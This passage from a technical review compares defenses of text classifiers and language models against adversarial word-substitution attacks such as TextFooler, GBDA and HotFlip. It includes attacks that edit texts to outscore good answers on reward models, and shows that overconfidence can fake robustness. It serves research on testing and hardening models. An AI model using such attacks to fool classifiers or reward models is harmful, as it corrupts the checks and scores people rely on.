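Zhu, Gu and colleagues attribute this to crossing the boundary. But guessing would give 50% accuracy on this task, so a classifier at 15% has learned to associate many cues with the wrong label. Accuracy would also fall this low if the attack had changed the sentences' meaning, as some of TextFooler's swaps do.

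The paper's own method, geometry-aware training, runs a word-substitution attack on training sentences, undoes the last swap, and adds the resulting sentences to the training data. It then applies embedding shifts to both the original and altered texts. With a single gradient step, it kept 58.3% accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, more than FreeLB++ with 50 steps. With 30 steps, it kept 52.5% on SST-2 and 59.0% on IMDB. FreeLB++ doesn't train on word substitutions, so part of geometry-aware training's lead may come from training on swaps similar to those used in the test.

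*GenFighter* (2024) tests FreeLB++ with the OpenAttack toolkit on three datasets. FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack on every dataset, by 4 to 19 points. The gain under BERT-Attack on AG News was 15.1 points, close to the 14.6 in TextDefender.

On RoBERTa, the training failed on two of the three datasets. Clean accuracy was 33.4% on AG News, which has four categories, and 51.8% on SST-2, which has two, while guessing would give about 25% and 50%. These runs used published code and preset settings. Zhu, Gu and colleagues combined their method with 30 uncapped steps on the same model and reached 93.2% clean accuracy on SST-2, so RoBERTa itself isn't the obstacle. A step of fixed length may be too large for one model's word vectors and suitable for another's, so the settings probably need tuning for each model.

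Results for plain FreeLB vary even more between papers. On AG News under TextFooler, Li and colleagues measured 31.6% accuracy, while *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports 49.9%, almost as high as FreeLB++ in TextDefender. On IMDB, the two papers nearly agree, at 29.4% and 28.9%. In *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), raising the number of candidates the attack could try per word from 12 to 50 lowered FreeLB's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 40.1% to 20.1%.

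### One gradient step and more training

Training with thirty steps is slow. In *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2025) needed about two hours to train BERT for one epoch on IMDB using PGD with only ten steps. They found that over 90% of the entries in a single-step perturbation had the same sign as those in a multi-step one. This suggests that successive steps mostly point the same way, so one longer step could replace several short ones.

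Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) computes each perturbation in a single step, starting from a small random shift in the direction used for the same text in the previous epoch. Each parameter update therefore needs two backward passes, compared with six for PGD with five steps, so FAT can train for 30 epochs with roughly the same computation as ten epochs of PGD.

The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent. The third dataset, QNLI, asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

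| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD, 10 passes | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| FAT, 10 passes | 37.8 | 37.1 | 29.1 |
| FAT, 30 passes | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

When both methods trained for the same number of passes, FAT clearly beat PGD only on IMDB. Most of FAT's advantage came from longer training, which added 19 to 33 points. When Yang and colleagues also ran PGD for 30 passes on IMDB, it came close to FAT. PGD may therefore have scored low in earlier comparisons partly because its training stopped too soon. Measuring how much the shifts themselves contribute would also require attacking a model trained for 30 passes without them.

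Yang and colleagues copied the first two rows from an earlier paper, so the size of the lead is less certain. They ran all the methods themselves on RoBERTa with IMDB reviews, where FAT kept 74.4% under TextFooler and the runner-up, TA-VAT, kept 66.8%. On BERT, FAT led the best rival on IMDB by 30 points.

They also varied the length of FAT's single step from 0.1 to 1.0. Robustness was highest at 0.2, which is within the range that Zhu, Cheng and colleagues had used for GLUE, and changed little between 0.1 and 0.4. Longer steps reduced both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. PGD had similarly made nearly all of its gain on AG News once its cap reached 0.1.

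### Gradient-based attacks and newer models

Unlike black-box attacks such as TextFooler, a white-box attack can read the model's internals, including its gradients. One such attack, GBDA, gives each candidate word at each position a probability, adjusts these probabilities by following the gradients, and draws altered texts from the result. Yang and colleagues ran it against BERT trained with FAT:

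| Attack | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |
| GBDA | 46.8 | 26.5 | 42.3 |
| GBDA, undefended BERT | 0.4 | 0.4 | 16.3 |

FAT gave real protection against GBDA, but on AG News its accuracy under GBDA was less than half its accuracy under TextFooler. The two attacks use different limits, so GBDA's access to gradients may not explain the whole drop. Yang and colleagues did not run GBDA against PGD or FreeLB++, which could lose more or less accuracy than FAT.

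FAT's protection almost disappeared against MAYA, which rephrases whole sentences as well as swapping words. On IMDB reviews, accuracy under attack was 8.8% with FAT and 4.3% for undefended BERT. Rephrasing can change the number and order of the words, while the training only moves the vectors of the existing words.

Two studies from 2026 extend the tests beyond BERT-sized classifiers. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied plain FreeLB, with the original caps and three steps, to Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, and tested it with word and character attacks from TextAttack. FreeLB raised accuracy under attack from 24.5% to 67.3% on FEVER, a fact-checking task, and from 40.6% to 65.0% on questions about social situations. But accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require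 combining several facts, and from 48.0% to 22.1% on commonsense questions.

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that protection against shifted vectors doesn't consistently carry over to word changes. Some of their accuracies and success rates don't add up to 100%, though they should for a model that answers every question. Recalculating the accuracies from the success rates changes several figures by up to 11 points, but FreeLB still helps on the same two tasks and hurts on the other two. The study doesn't include FreeLB++, so it can't show whether more steps would have prevented the losses.

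*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) directly compares training on embedding shifts with training on word changes. The models it tests score texts, either to find search results (retrievers and rerankers) or to rate a chatbot's answers (reward models). The attacker edits a bad text until it outscores a good one. One attack, HotFlip, uses gradients to choose replacements, and the other takes replacements from a language model's predictions.

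The table gives the average number of editing steps before an attack succeeded, counting each failure as 512, the maximum allowed.

| Model and attack | No defense | One-step PGD | Training on HotFlip edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, HotFlip | 16.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Retriever, predicted words | 33.9 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 61.8 | 76.2 | 178 |
| Reranker, predicted words | 87.6 | 90.9 | 111 |
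| Reward model, HotFlip | 93.8 | 123 | 258 |
| Reward model, predicted words | 48.6 | 65.8 | 76.2 |

PGD slowed every attack, but training on actual edits slowed them more in five of the six cases. Its advantage was largest against HotFlip, the attack the defender had used to produce the training texts. The two methods were closer against predicted words, a kind of edit that neither defense had trained on.

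These attackers had far larger budgets than those in TextDefender, with up to 256 candidate texts at each of the 512 steps, and they succeeded against the PGD-trained models at least 92% of the time. Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets made the same models look more robust than they were. However, they chose the size of PGD's shift that gave the lowest loss on unaltered texts. As with the original FreeLB, that choice favors ordinary accuracy, and a larger shift might have given more protection.

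## Apparent robustness caused by overconfident models

Most of the comparisons so far treat a failed attack as a sign that the classifier resisted it, though an attack can also fail because the classifier's outputs give its search no useful information, as happened when SAFER and RanMASK reported majority votes. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found the same problem in single classifiers. They tripled a classifier's accuracy under TextFooler by making it more confident, without changing any of its predictions. The whole gain disappeared when they rescaled the confidence before attacking.

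### How overconfidence blocks the search

A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. A temperature *T* controls the conversion. With logits *l*₁, …, *l*_C, the probability of label *y* is

*P*(*y*) = exp(*l*_y / *T*) / Σ exp(*l*_c / *T*).

The temperature *T* is normally 1. Lowering it pushes the top label's probability toward 1, and raising it makes all the probabilities more equal. Neither changes which label is most probable, so the predictions stay the same.

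Attacks such as TextFooler rely on these probabilities at every step. Yoo and colleagues define the quantity that the search tries to raise as 1 − *P*(*y*), where *y* is the correct label.

Take an invented film review with logits of 2 for "positive", the correct label, and −1 for "negative". With two labels, only the difference *m* between the logits matters:

*P*(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* / *T*)).

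In the table, swaps A and B are two replacements for the same word, and swap C replaces another word.

| Text | *m* | *P*(positive), *T* = 1 | *P*(positive), *T* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ |
| Swap A | 1.4 | 0.802 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁶¹ |
| Swap B | 2.9 | 0.948 | 1 − 1 × 10⁻¹²⁶ |
| Swaps A and C | −0.3 | 0.426 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker can tell that A is better than B, keeps it, and then finds C. At 0.01, the same two swaps still change the label, but software usually stores these probabilities to about seven digits, so the first three values all become exactly 1. The attacker sees no change in the score until *m* falls below about 0.17, and a greedy search moves on from a word if no replacement lowers the score.

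Raina and colleagues describe the remaining signal as noisy. With two labels, this noise seems to come mainly from rounding. *P*(positive) rises with *m* at any temperature, so an attacker who could compare the probabilities exactly would put the swaps in the same order at a temperature of 0.01 as at 1. But when Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review by importance, as TextFooler does, for a classifier and its overconfident copy, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

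The loss of signal probably hurts the attacker more when choosing between replacements than when ranking words, since Yoo and colleagues' attacks on short film reviews worked almost as well when they chose which words to replace in random order.

### One classifier at different temperatures

For their main test, Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short film reviews that other papers call MR. They trained the classifier three times and averaged the results. They then made one copy overconfident and another underconfident by changing only the temperature, and ran four attacks with TextAttack's default settings. The table gives accuracy in percent. The third row shows the overconfident copy after calibration, which means they fitted a new temperature to it before attacking it.

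| Classifier | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 | 31.39 |
| Overconfident | 88.96 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 | 37.71 |
| Overconfident, then calibrated | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 | 31.39 |
| Underconfident | 88.96 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 | 31.21 |

The versions in all four rows make the same predictions, so a text that fools one fools the others. An attacker can therefore search for adversarial texts on the calibrated copy and submit them to the overconfident one. When TextFooler attacked the overconfident copy directly, it still flipped 39% of the reviews that the classifier had right, compared with 80% for the ordinary version. A single word swap was probably enough for many of the 39%.

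Raina and colleagues don't state which temperature they used for the overconfident copy, but its average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.98%, up from 97.08%. On reviews altered by PWWS, average confidence rose more, from 86.04% to 99.95%.

The underconfident copy had an average confidence of 50.00007%, yet it gained only about three points under TextFooler. Rounding may explain this too, because the software can still represent about a dozen distinct values between 50% and 50.00007%, enough for a rough comparison of swaps.

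The size of the effect varies with the data. Overconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.77% to 16.62% on tweets labeled by emotion, and from 31.63% to 84.79% on AG News. News items are longer, so attacks on them probably depend more on combining several word swaps.

### Overconfidence as a side effect of training

Training can unintentionally have the same effect on a classifier as setting its temperature to 0.01. Raina and colleagues noticed this when they adapted DDi-AT, a robustness method for image classifiers, to text. The trained model was almost 100% confident in nearly every prediction.

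They traced this to gradient normalization, which scales every gradient for the model's parameters to length 1 before the update. (FreeLB normalizes a different gradient, the one for the shift of the word vectors.) The more common technique, gradient clipping, shortens only gradients above a set length and did not cause overconfidence. This is likely because gradients normally shrink as a model fits its training data, which slows training. Normalization removes that slowdown, so training can keep pushing the logits apart.

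The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Training | Without normalization | With normalization | With normalization, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 19.92 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| DDi-AT | not given | 56.54 | 18.36 |

With calibration, PGD with normalization is no better than an undefended classifier under TextFooler, though it looks like a major advance without calibration. Raina and colleagues report a similar drop for ASCC, from 54.32% to 15.13%. However, the calibrated figures for ASCC are identical to those for ASCC without normalization under all four attacks, so they may have been copied.

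Ordinary PGD and FreeLB don't show the artifact on this dataset. They kept 19.92% and 19.51% under TextFooler, and calibration changed those figures by no more than 0.02 points. Both are only slightly above the undefended classifier's 17.82%, and FreeLB's gain is within the variation between training runs. Under PWWS, the gains were larger and also remained after calibration, when PGD kept 26.74% and FreeLB 24.35%, compared with 20.46% for the undefended classifier.

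Overconfidence can also reverse a ranking. Raina and colleagues trained DDi-AT using three, five and seven steps to find each shift of the word vectors. Before calibration, accuracy under PWWS fell from 61.07% to 55.53% to 40.06% as the steps increased. After calibration it was 23.08%, 31.08% and 31.21%, so the three-step version, which had looked the most robust, was the least robust.

### Two temperature checks

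Raina and colleagues ask researchers to rescale the logits in every robustness test, and they propose two ways to choose the temperature. In both, the tester attacks the rescaled model and then runs the altered texts through the original one.

The cheaper method fits the temperature to unaltered, labeled validation texts by minimizing the usual training loss:

*T*ₐ = argmin over *T* of Σ −log *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*; *T*).

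The tester classifies the validation texts once, saves the logits and adjusts a single number. Raina and colleagues say that every evaluation should include at least this check.

Fitting the temperature worked on all the overconfident models but failed on the underconfident one, where accuracy under TextFooler was 20.98% before fitting and 21.89% after. The average confidence stayed at almost exactly 50%, so the fit barely changed anything. Raina and colleagues explain that correcting an underconfident model requires a temperature between 0 and 1, which is a narrow range for the fitting procedure to find.

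The target was even narrower here. An average confidence of 50.00007% implies they had divided the logits by more than a million, so the fit had to reach a temperature below one millionth. Fitting the logarithm of the temperature would probably help. A tester can also spot the failure by comparing average confidence with accuracy. After a successful fit, the overconfident model had 90.36% confidence and 88.96% accuracy.

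The more expensive method looks directly for the temperature at which the attack does the most damage:

*T*ₐ = argmin over *T* of *Q*(*T*),

where *Q*(*T*) is accuracy under attack when the attacker searches at temperature *T*. In the tests, *Q* was high at both extremes and low in between, so a standard search for the minimum of a curve could find the best value. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug on the validation texts for this search, then used the resulting temperature for all four attacks. It brought the underconfident model back to 17.82% under TextFooler.

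Each temperature tried requires a complete attack on the validation set, and the published code allows for about 15 such attacks. Someone attacking a commercial service would also have to send many near-identical texts, which the operator might notice and block. Fitting the temperature on clean data requires only ordinary-looking queries.

Both methods need the logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. A researcher who has the model can get these, but an outsider who receives only a rounded probability of 1 can't undo the scaling.

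Two other approaches worked less well. Trying altered texts created on an undefended model against the DDi-AT model left 52.47% accuracy under TextFooler, although calibration had shown that the true figure was at most 18.36%. Platt scaling, which fits more numbers than a single temperature, was unstable and made the underconfident model appear far more robust, at 70.33%.

Attacks that use only the predicted label avoid the problem, since rescaling doesn't change the label. In *LimeAttack* (2023), one such attack succeeded against undefended BERT on 29.1% of sentence pairs from SNLI, and on 15.8% when BERT had been trained with ASCC. Confidence scores can't explain that reduction, but the attack was limited to 100 queries and was weak even against the undefended model, so a model that withstands it may still be easy to fool. Researchers are still working on label-only attacks for small query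 budgets, as in *LBA* (2026).

### Gains from high-temperature training

Raina and colleagues also tested whether temperature could make a model more robust in a way that calibration doesn't undo. They divided the logits by a high temperature during training and set the temperature back to 1 afterward. The high temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so training pushes the logits further apart to reduce the loss. At a temperature of 1, those widely spaced logits make the model extremely overconfident.

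Image researchers had tried something similar in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities. According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), both networks train at a high temperature, and the deployed one runs at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that the method enlarged the logits, which made standard attacks fail. After shrinking the logits and making two minor changes to the attack, they could force a chosen wrong label on 96.4% of handwritten-digit images.

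In the text experiments, part of the gain was real. On Rotten Tomatoes, a DeBERTa model trained at temperature 200 appeared to keep 56.62% accuracy under TextFooler, but it kept 26.83% after calibration. The same training at temperature 1 gave 18.79%, so about a fifth of the apparent gain was real. Calibrated accuracy also rose from 21.36% to 31.49% under PWWS and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point.

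The results on other datasets were less consistent. The table gives calibrated accuracy under TextFooler, with the standard deviation across training runs. Most results are for the most favorable temperature. The tweet results use the temperature from Raina and colleagues' main comparison, and the results for the full AG News data use the highest temperature they tried.

| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Higher temperature |
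|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.79 ± 0.48 | 26.83 ± 4.57 (at 200) |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 5.43 ± 0.43 | 9.17 ± 0.48 (at 10) |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 38.83 ± 3.92 | 43.92 ± 5.63 (at 10) |
| QNLI | 20.71 ± 3.17 | 23.46 ± 1.70 (at 50) |
| Tweets by emotion | 6.53 ± 1.30 | 6.42 ± 1.58 (at 20) |
| AG News, full training data | 29.46 ± 0.19 | 23.50 ± 2.07 (at 20) |
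| AG News, 10,000 training texts | 32.33 ± 2.32 | 38.33 ± 2.89 (at 10) |

The gain on CoLA is clear, but the classifier is still easy to fool. The gains on MRPC and QNLI could be due to variation between runs, and choosing the best of several temperatures makes them look larger. On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under TextFooler to 11.82% but lowered clean accuracy by seven points.

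On AG News, high-temperature training made the classifier less robust with the full training data but more robust with about a tenth of it. Raina and colleagues don't explain why. The amount of data can't be the only factor, because high-temperature training didn't reduce robustness on QNLI, which has slightly more training texts than AG News.

They suggest that widening the gaps between logits makes the model more robust by moving it further from the decision boundary. This can't be the whole explanation, since scaling up all the logits by the same factor doesn't move the boundary, and calibration reverses the scaling. High-temperature training must also change how the model responds to particular words.

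Combining high-temperature training with other defenses added little. On Rotten Tomatoes, training at temperature 200 scored 26.83% alone, 24.55% with PGD and 25.17% with FreeLB. These differences are within the variation between runs.

### What earlier comparisons leave open

Overconfidence could have produced gains as large as any in TextDefender. On AG News, FreeLB++ raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 32.4 points, and changing only the temperature raised DeBERTa's by 53 points. The two tests used different models and attack limits, but overconfidence can clearly raise accuracy enough to change a ranking. Li and colleagues describe no temperature check, and none of their four measures shows how confident the models were. Overconfidence could also have inflated results in the later benchmark by Wang and Lin, where temperature-trained models did best.

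This doesn't show that the earlier gains were false. The calibrated results for ordinary PGD and FreeLB are some evidence that embedding-perturbation training doesn't cause the artifact by itself. But Raina and colleagues calibrated these methods only on Rotten Tomatoes, where the methods helped little under TextFooler. On AG News, PGD and FreeLB raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 31.63% to 45.86% and 44.13%, respectively, but those figures are uncalibrated. The models also trained with five short steps, so the tests provide little evidence about FreeLB++ with 30 steps.

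Most of FAT's advantage over PGD comes from longer training, which often makes classifiers more confident, so this gain needs the same check. When Raina and colleagues doubled ordinary training with normalized gradients from five passes to ten, calibrated accuracy under TextFooler stayed at 18.8%. Their experiment didn't shift embeddings and used fewer passes than FAT, so it doesn't show how much of FAT's gain is real. Anyone who still has the trained models could find out by fitting a temperature and repeating the attacks.

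## The 2025 benchmark across more tasks and models

TextDefender compared eleven defenses on a single model, BERT, using news items and film reviews. In January 2025, Wang and Lin presented a comparison of eight defenses on four models and added tasks such as comparing two sentences and answering questions. Two methods that raise the temperature during training performed best by a wide margin. In experiments by Raina and colleagues, the same kind of training had produced extremely overconfident classifiers that lost much of their apparent robustness after calibration.

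### Six datasets and two attacks at their default settings

Among the datasets, SST-2 and MR contain short film reviews, and MRPC and SciTail contain sentence pairs. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. SIQA has three answer choices per question, and CSQA has five.

Wang and Lin trained BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3 on the first four datasets. BGE-M3 is a larger model, with 567 million parameters, that turns texts into vectors for uses such as search. They tested only RoBERTa on the multiple-choice questions. They attacked every text in each test set, more than 1,000 per dataset. For SIQA and CSQA they used the validation sets because the test answers are not public.

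The 2025 benchmark includes only defenses that need no synonym list, which rules out DNE, ASCC and SAFER. RanMASK and FreeLB++ meet this requirement, but the benchmark doesn't include them.

The attacks were TextFooler and TextBugger with TextAttack's default settings. (The multiple-choice questions faced only TextFooler.) These settings are looser than TextDefender's, as the limits on TextFooler show:

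| Limit on TextFooler | TextDefender | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates per word | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest sentence similarity | 0.84 | 0.84, but no check on texts of fewer than 15 words |
| Changed words | 30% of a news item, 10% of a film review | No cap |
| Queries | 50 per word of the text | No cap |

The figure of 0.84 comes from a programming error. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, TextFooler was supposed to require a similarity of 0.5, on a scale based on the angle between two sentence vectors. The original program left out a division by π, so it applied a limit of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.84. The default recipe reproduces that limit.

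The looser limits have a large effect on short texts such as SST-2 sentences, many of which get no similarity check. Undefended BERT's accuracy under attack on SST-2 was 6.6% in this benchmark, while Zhu, Gu and colleagues had measured 32.8% under limits close to TextDefender's. Accuracies in this benchmark therefore can't be compared directly with TextDefender's.

By default, the TextFooler recipe edits only the hypothesis when a dataset labels its two sentences "premise" and "hypothesis", which makes the attack weaker. This probably explains why undefended BERT kept 44.5% accuracy on SciTail but only 2.3% on MRPC, where the attack could edit both sentences.

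### Small gains from embedding-perturbation training

RoBERTa is the only model with results on all six datasets. The table gives its percentage accuracy under the TextFooler attack. TTSO means training at a temperature of 10, and TTSO++ is Wang and Lin's variant of it.

| Defense | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | SIQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.80 | 6.75 | 6.09 | 42.80 | 57.98 | 48.24 |
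| PGD | 8.79 | 6.29 | 5.28 | 43.27 | 58.39 | 48.01 |
| FreeLB | 6.43 | 5.53 | 6.38 | 44.21 | 59.01 | 48.73 |
| TA-VAT | 9.23 | 6.19 | 9.97 | 46.38 | 62.33 | 48.51 |
| Flooding-X | 5.44 | 7.79 | 4.75 | 43.32 | 57.98 | 47.42 |
| Label smoothing | 11.64 | 20.83 | 9.22 | 45.58 | 59.77 | 48.48 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.50 | 17.07 | 10.61 | 44.17 | 59.77 | 46.76 |
| TTSO | 45.63 | 42.40 | 46.38 | 51.27 | 59.21 | 49.12 |
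| TTSO++ | 48.93 | 43.39 | 50.43 | 53.23 | 63.01 | 50.89 |

FreeLB made almost no difference to RoBERTa. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy from 6.59% to 8.57% and DeBERTa's from 8.57% to 10.32%. These gains are barely detectable, because sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 1.8 points on SST-2.

Across the four classification datasets and four models, FreeLB's effect under TextFooler ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 9.2 points for BERT on MRPC. The median was a gain of about one point. FreeLB did somewhat better under TextBugger, adding 4 to 5 points on SST-2 for BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

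These results contrast with FreeLB++'s gain of 32 points in TextDefender, but they don't contradict it. Wang and Lin used TextDefender's default training settings: five steps of length 0.03, a random start of at most 0.05 and a cap of 1. The shift can therefore never be longer than

0.05 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.20,

so the cap has no effect. In that respect the method already resembles FreeLB++, but with five steps instead of the 10 or 30 that Li and colleagues chose. Thirty steps of the same length could move the vectors almost five times as far. The benchmark therefore shows that FreeLB with these default settings gives little protection on short texts, and leaves open what longer training shifts would do.

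FreeLB may have taken fewer than five steps. When Wang and Lin timed the training of RoBERTa on three datasets, FreeLB took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary training, and PGD took 4.1 to 10.2 times as long. If both had used five steps, their times should have been much closer, because FreeLB would need five backward passes per batch and PGD six.

### Label smoothing and Flooding-X

Ordinary training pushes the probability of the correct label toward 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target, to 90% for example, and divides the rest among the other labels. Wang and Lin tested the standard version and an adversarial variant. Both add only 10% to 20% to training time.

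Smoothing usually helped more than embedding-perturbation training on the film-review datasets. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the standard version of smoothing raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 8.57% to 22.24%, and the adversarial version raised RoBERTa's from 7.80% to 23.50%. Neither version was reliably better, and both versions made little difference on the commonsense questions.

Part of smoothing's lead may come from tuning. Wang and Lin tried five smoothing strengths, from 0.1 to 0.5, but ran PGD, FreeLB and TA-VAT only at their default settings. The overconfidence artifact is unlikely to explain the gains, though, because smoothing trains the model to avoid extreme probabilities.

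Flooding-X tries to prevent overconfidence by holding the training loss near a preset level instead of letting it approach zero. Wang and Lin describe it as consistently weak. On SST-2, it lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3 under TextFooler, but it raised BERT's from 6.59% to 11.64%, a larger gain than any of the three embedding methods achieved.

### How much of the temperature gain is real?

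On SST-2, TTSO raised all four models' accuracy under TextFooler by 35 to 46 points. It adds almost no computation, because dividing the logits by 10 requires no extra passes through the network. Wang and Lin attribute its success to softer predictions, which they say counteract the illusion of robustness that Raina and colleagues described.

The predictions are softer only while the higher temperature is in place. A two-label classifier needs logits about 35 apart to be 97% confident at a temperature of 10. If the temperature then goes back to 1, the confidence gets so close to 1 that ordinary software rounds it to exactly 1, which is enough to disrupt an attacker's search.

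Raina and colleagues measured accuracy after removing this effect, using the same MR test set and also TextAttack's default TextFooler. The table compares their calibrated results with those of Wang and Lin, who describe no calibration before their attacks. All figures are percent accuracy under TextFooler.

| Model | Wang and Lin, no defense | Wang and Lin, temperature 10 | Calibrated, temperature 1 | Calibrated, temperature 10 |
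|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.94 | 35.27 | 21.01 | 25.88 |
| RoBERTa | 6.75 | 42.40 | 17.01 | 21.96 |
| DeBERTa | 9.94 | 47.84 | 18.79 | 23.23 |

The gain from training at temperature 10 was 31 to 38 points in Wang and Lin's tests and 4 to 5 points in the calibrated tests. Raina and colleagues found a similarly large gain for DeBERTa at temperature 200, and about four fifths of it disappeared after calibration. Much of TTSO's advantage is therefore probably an artifact of overconfidence.

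This is an inference from two separate studies, whose setups differed in several ways:

- **Model version.** Wang and Lin used the third version of DeBERTa. Raina and colleagues cite the original 2020 paper and had slightly lower accuracy on unaltered reviews (88.96% compared with 90.71%).
- **Gradient normalization.** Raina and colleagues used it in their high-temperature training, and Wang and Lin don't mention it. It probably isn't the reason for the gap, because at temperature 200 calibrated accuracy under TextFooler was 26.83% with normalization and 26.85% without it.
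- **Training.** Wang and Lin trained for four epochs and chose among three learning rates, while Raina and colleagues trained for five epochs at a fixed rate and averaged three runs.
- **Starting point.** Undefended models did much worse in Wang and Lin's tests, although the attack recipe had the same name and settings. An easier attack therefore can't explain why their TTSO models did so much better.
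- **Temperature during the attack.** Wang and Lin call TTSO a training-time method, which implies that they removed the temperature afterward, but they don't say so explicitly. If they left it at 10, the models' confidence would have been roughly normal and the artifact would not arise.

The query counts are also consistent with the artifact. Under TextBugger on SST-2, RoBERTa kept 52.5% accuracy with adversarial label smoothing and 56.8% with TTSO, but the average number of queries rose from 49 to 102. When the score doesn't change, the search keeps trying candidates without accepting any. But the same thing would happen if single swaps really didn't affect the model, so we can't tell from the counts which explanation is right.

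The small gains on the commonsense questions also fit this explanation. TextFooler made only about 16 queries per SIQA question and 12 per CSQA question, so it had little chance to combine several word swaps, and overconfidence had little search to disrupt. But the attack was weak on these questions even against the undefended model, which left less room for any defense to help.

If calibration reduced TTSO's gain on MR to about five points, TTSO would no longer rank first there, because standard label smoothing gained 7.5 to 14 points, depending on the model. Repeating the attacks with a fitted temperature would show whether the ranking changes.

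### What TTSO++ adds

TTSO++ lets the temperature vary with the model's uncertainty about each text:

*T* = *T*_base + *α* · *H*(*p*),

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure that is zero when the model is certain and highest when all labels are equally likely. Wang and Lin set *T*_base to 10 and *α* to 0.5.

With two labels, the entropy can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. So the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35, a range of 3.5%. With CSQA's five answer choices, the temperature can reach 10.8.

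The paper also gives two opposite accounts of how uncertainty affects the temperature. Where it introduces the formula, it says that an uncertain prediction should get a lower temperature, to sharpen it. In the discussion of results, it says that higher entropy leads to a higher temperature, and only this later account matches the formula.

TTSO++ nevertheless had higher accuracy under attack than TTSO in every comparison, including eight on BGE-M3 and two on commonsense questions. Such a small change in temperature probably didn't cause this. In the calibrated tests on MR, doubling the temperature from 10 to 20 barely changed DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler, which was 23.23% at 10 and 23.14% at 20. Wang and Lin report one result per model and no spread over repeated training runs. Repeated runs could show whether the lead comes from the formula or from another difference in how they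 trained the two versions.

### The case for leaving out generative models

Wang and Lin considered testing generative language models, which answer a written instruction instead of choosing among labels through a trained output layer. They decided against it mainly because such models were less accurate on unaltered texts. The table gives this accuracy in percent. The generative models received instructions to reason step by step, with no further training or examples.

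| Model | SST-2 | MR | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.54 | 85.55 | 84.40 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.22 | 90.71 | 87.94 |
| Phi-3, 3.8 billion parameters | 87.19 | 83.44 | 74.29 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 90.12 | 84.13 | 78.49 |

The argument was weak even in early 2025, because both generative models were small and were compared with classifiers trained on thousands of labeled examples for each task. Wang and Lin's table also lists stronger results from earlier papers. With five examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B reached 88.92% on MR, slightly above fine-tuned RoBERTa, and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 reached 98% on SST-2, above DeBERTa.

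The accuracy gap between generative models and fine-tuned classifiers has since narrowed or disappeared, depending on the task. In *LBA*'s tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly classified 91.5% of unaltered MR reviews, about the same as the best fine-tuned model in the benchmark. On AG News it scored 89.4%, while fine-tuned classifiers scored roughly 94%. Far more capable models are now available, so low accuracy is no longer a general reason to leave generative models out.

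Fine-tuning a generative model removes the objection more directly. Half a year after the benchmark, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a generative model from Alibaba, on SST-2. It classified 93.47% of unaltered sentences correctly, about as many as RoBERTa, but its accuracy fell to 5.66% under TextFooler, so on this task it was as easy to attack as the older models.

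Wang and Lin's other reasons are stronger. Generative models cost more to run, and their answers depend on how the tester words the instruction, which makes it hard to separate the model's robustness from the prompt's. The default attacks also need a confidence score for each label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks generative models used as classifiers, which answer in words that a program then maps to a label. A benchmark for such systems would need attacks that work without scores.

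### A follow-up with more datasets

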